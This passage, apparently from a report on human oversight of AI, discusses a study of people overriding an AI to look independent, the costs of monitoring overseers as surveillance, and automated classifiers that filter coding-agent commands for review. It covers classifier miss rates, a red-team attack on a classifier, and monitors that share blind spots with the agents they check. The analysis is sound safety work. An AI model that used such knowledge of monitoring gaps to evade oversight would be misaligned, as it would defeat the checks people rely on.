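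People may also override an AI to look independent. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) asked 220 people to identify 50 blurred images. After each answer, they saw a suggestion from an AI that was right 85% of the time, and they could switch to it. They could earn a $5 bonus for a correct answer in one randomly chosen round. Everyone then joined a short video call to learn whether they had won. Half knew from the start that the researcher would also use the call to review how often they had followed the AI and compare that with the average.

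This small change made people follow the AI less and do worse:

| | No review of AI use | AI use to be reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all rounds | 44% | 39.5% |
| Kept their own answer when the AI disagreed | 21% | 28% |
| Final answers correct | 80.9% | 78.2% |

The review raised the override rate by about a third, but for every ten suggestions people rejected because of it, they lost about six correct answers. The effect lasted through all 50 rounds. A manager who tracked overrides might have concluded from the increase that people were thinking for themselves. More people in the reviewed group said they felt uncomfortable about the call (42, compared with 27).

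The participants' first answers were right only 47% of the time, so rejecting the AI was usually a mistake. Where people know things the AI does not, the same pressure might lead them to catch more errors. The review also covered how often participants used the AI, not how well they judged its suggestions. A company could tell overseers that it looks at both the errors they miss and the correct actions they stop. Overriding at random would then make their record worse, which might remove the incentive to override for show, but Almog did not test this.

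Pressure from monitoring may also affect some groups more than others. In an exploratory analysis, the drop in AI use was 9.6 points larger among non-white participants than among white participants, who showed no response. This difference may not replicate, because the subgroups were small and Almog also compared participants by gender and age. If it does, monitoring override rates could worsen the work of some employees but not others.

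The law could create a similar incentive. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that a rule aimed only at automation bias may encourage providers to design systems that lead people to reject too many outputs. The deployer and the people affected by the decisions would then bear the consequences of needless overrides.

### Monitoring as surveillance

Logging how many seconds each person spends on each decision is intrusive because it records their working day in detail. Employees who expect managers to judge them by the log also have reason to distort it, for example by leaving a prompt open while they do something else so that the review looks longer. If they do, the log is no longer a reliable measure of how long they spend on reviews.

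False alarms strengthen the objection. With a threshold of 3, twelve developers whose oversight has not changed would together set off about ten alarms a year. A manager who gave a formal warning after each alarm would mostly be punishing developers for chance variation.

The case for monitoring is that people other than the overseers bear the consequences of poor oversight. In Tempe, a pedestrian might have lived if Uber had watched the recordings it already had. A person denied a loan or flagged as a suspect also has an interest in whether anyone really reviewed the decision.

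An employer can limit the intrusion and keep the benefit by showing individual results only to the overseer and a small safety team, giving managers the team's figures, deleting detailed timings after a fixed period and keeping the results out of pay decisions. The EDPS recommends that when oversight fails, causes in the system, such as more alerts than anyone could handle, be considered before blaming the individual. These protections also make the data more accurate, because people have less reason to manipulate figures that can't hurt them. But they depend on trust, and if an employer breaks its promise once, staff will have good reason to treat every later measurement as an assessment of their performance.

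### Replacing routine approval

An alternative is to let automated checks handle routine actions and ask people to decide only rare, high-stakes cases.

The evidence for this is strongest for coding agents. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the paid testers did, and adding the testers' review would have stopped very few of the rest. Many users have already turned their prompts off, so in practice the alternative to automated checks is often no check at all. Developers can also fix a classifier's weaknesses for all users at once. Anthropic strengthened auto mode after Apollo Research attacked it with synthetic failures, and the share of these attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

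The argument has support beyond Anthropic. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft has argued for sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions to human reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues want to strengthen human oversight, but they also propose automated checks for whatever does not need human judgment, because they treat expert attention as scarce.

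Filtering also makes the remaining review easier to do well. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. A classifier that catches 89% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 1,088 actions. About 8% of these would be dangerous, compared with 0.1% of all actions. Reviewers would have far fewer actions to read, and people miss fewer errors when errors are more common.

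In its case for auto mode, Anthropic argues only against asking people to approve every command, since it still advises human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

### What would still need measuring

Human lapses still matter when a classifier filters actions for review. If the classifier in the example blocked everything it flagged, 11 dangerous actions would get through, but 999 harmless ones would be blocked. Letting people approve flagged actions would allow the harmless ones to proceed, but also some of the dangerous ones. If people stop 80% of the flagged dangerous actions, 29 dangerous actions get through in total, and if that share falls to 40%, 64 do. The company would therefore need to know how often people approve dangerous actions that the classifier has flagged.

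Erosion is harder to detect with fewer cases. A developer whose agent takes 2,000 actions a month would see about 22 flagged requests. If one in twenty were planted, the cumulative-sum chart with a threshold of 3 would take nearly two years to detect a fall from 80% to 60%. Pooling data from twelve developers would reduce this to about two months, but only for a decline that they all shared. No chart would work for a senior manager who makes three major decisions a year, so the company would have to rely on drills and on comparing the manager's first opinion with the final decision.

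The company must also find out what the classifier misses, since people never see those actions. In the example, 11 of the 98,912 unflagged actions are dangerous, so a random audit of 3,000 would most likely find none. It is more practical to plant errors and to focus audits on actions the classifier nearly flagged. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they check, so people outside the team that built the classifier should design some of the tests.

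People may also become less able to handle the few cases they receive. The plant operators Bainbridge described lost skills they rarely used, and a developer who no longer reads ordinary commands may find it harder to recognize an unusual one. The company could track this by giving developers the same set of unfiltered reference cases every few months.

Finally, the company should report what share of actions reaches a person. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from Anthropic's published figures that its automated monitors cover 50 to 100 million transcripts of internal agent activity a week. People review about 50 of these, or one in every one to two million.
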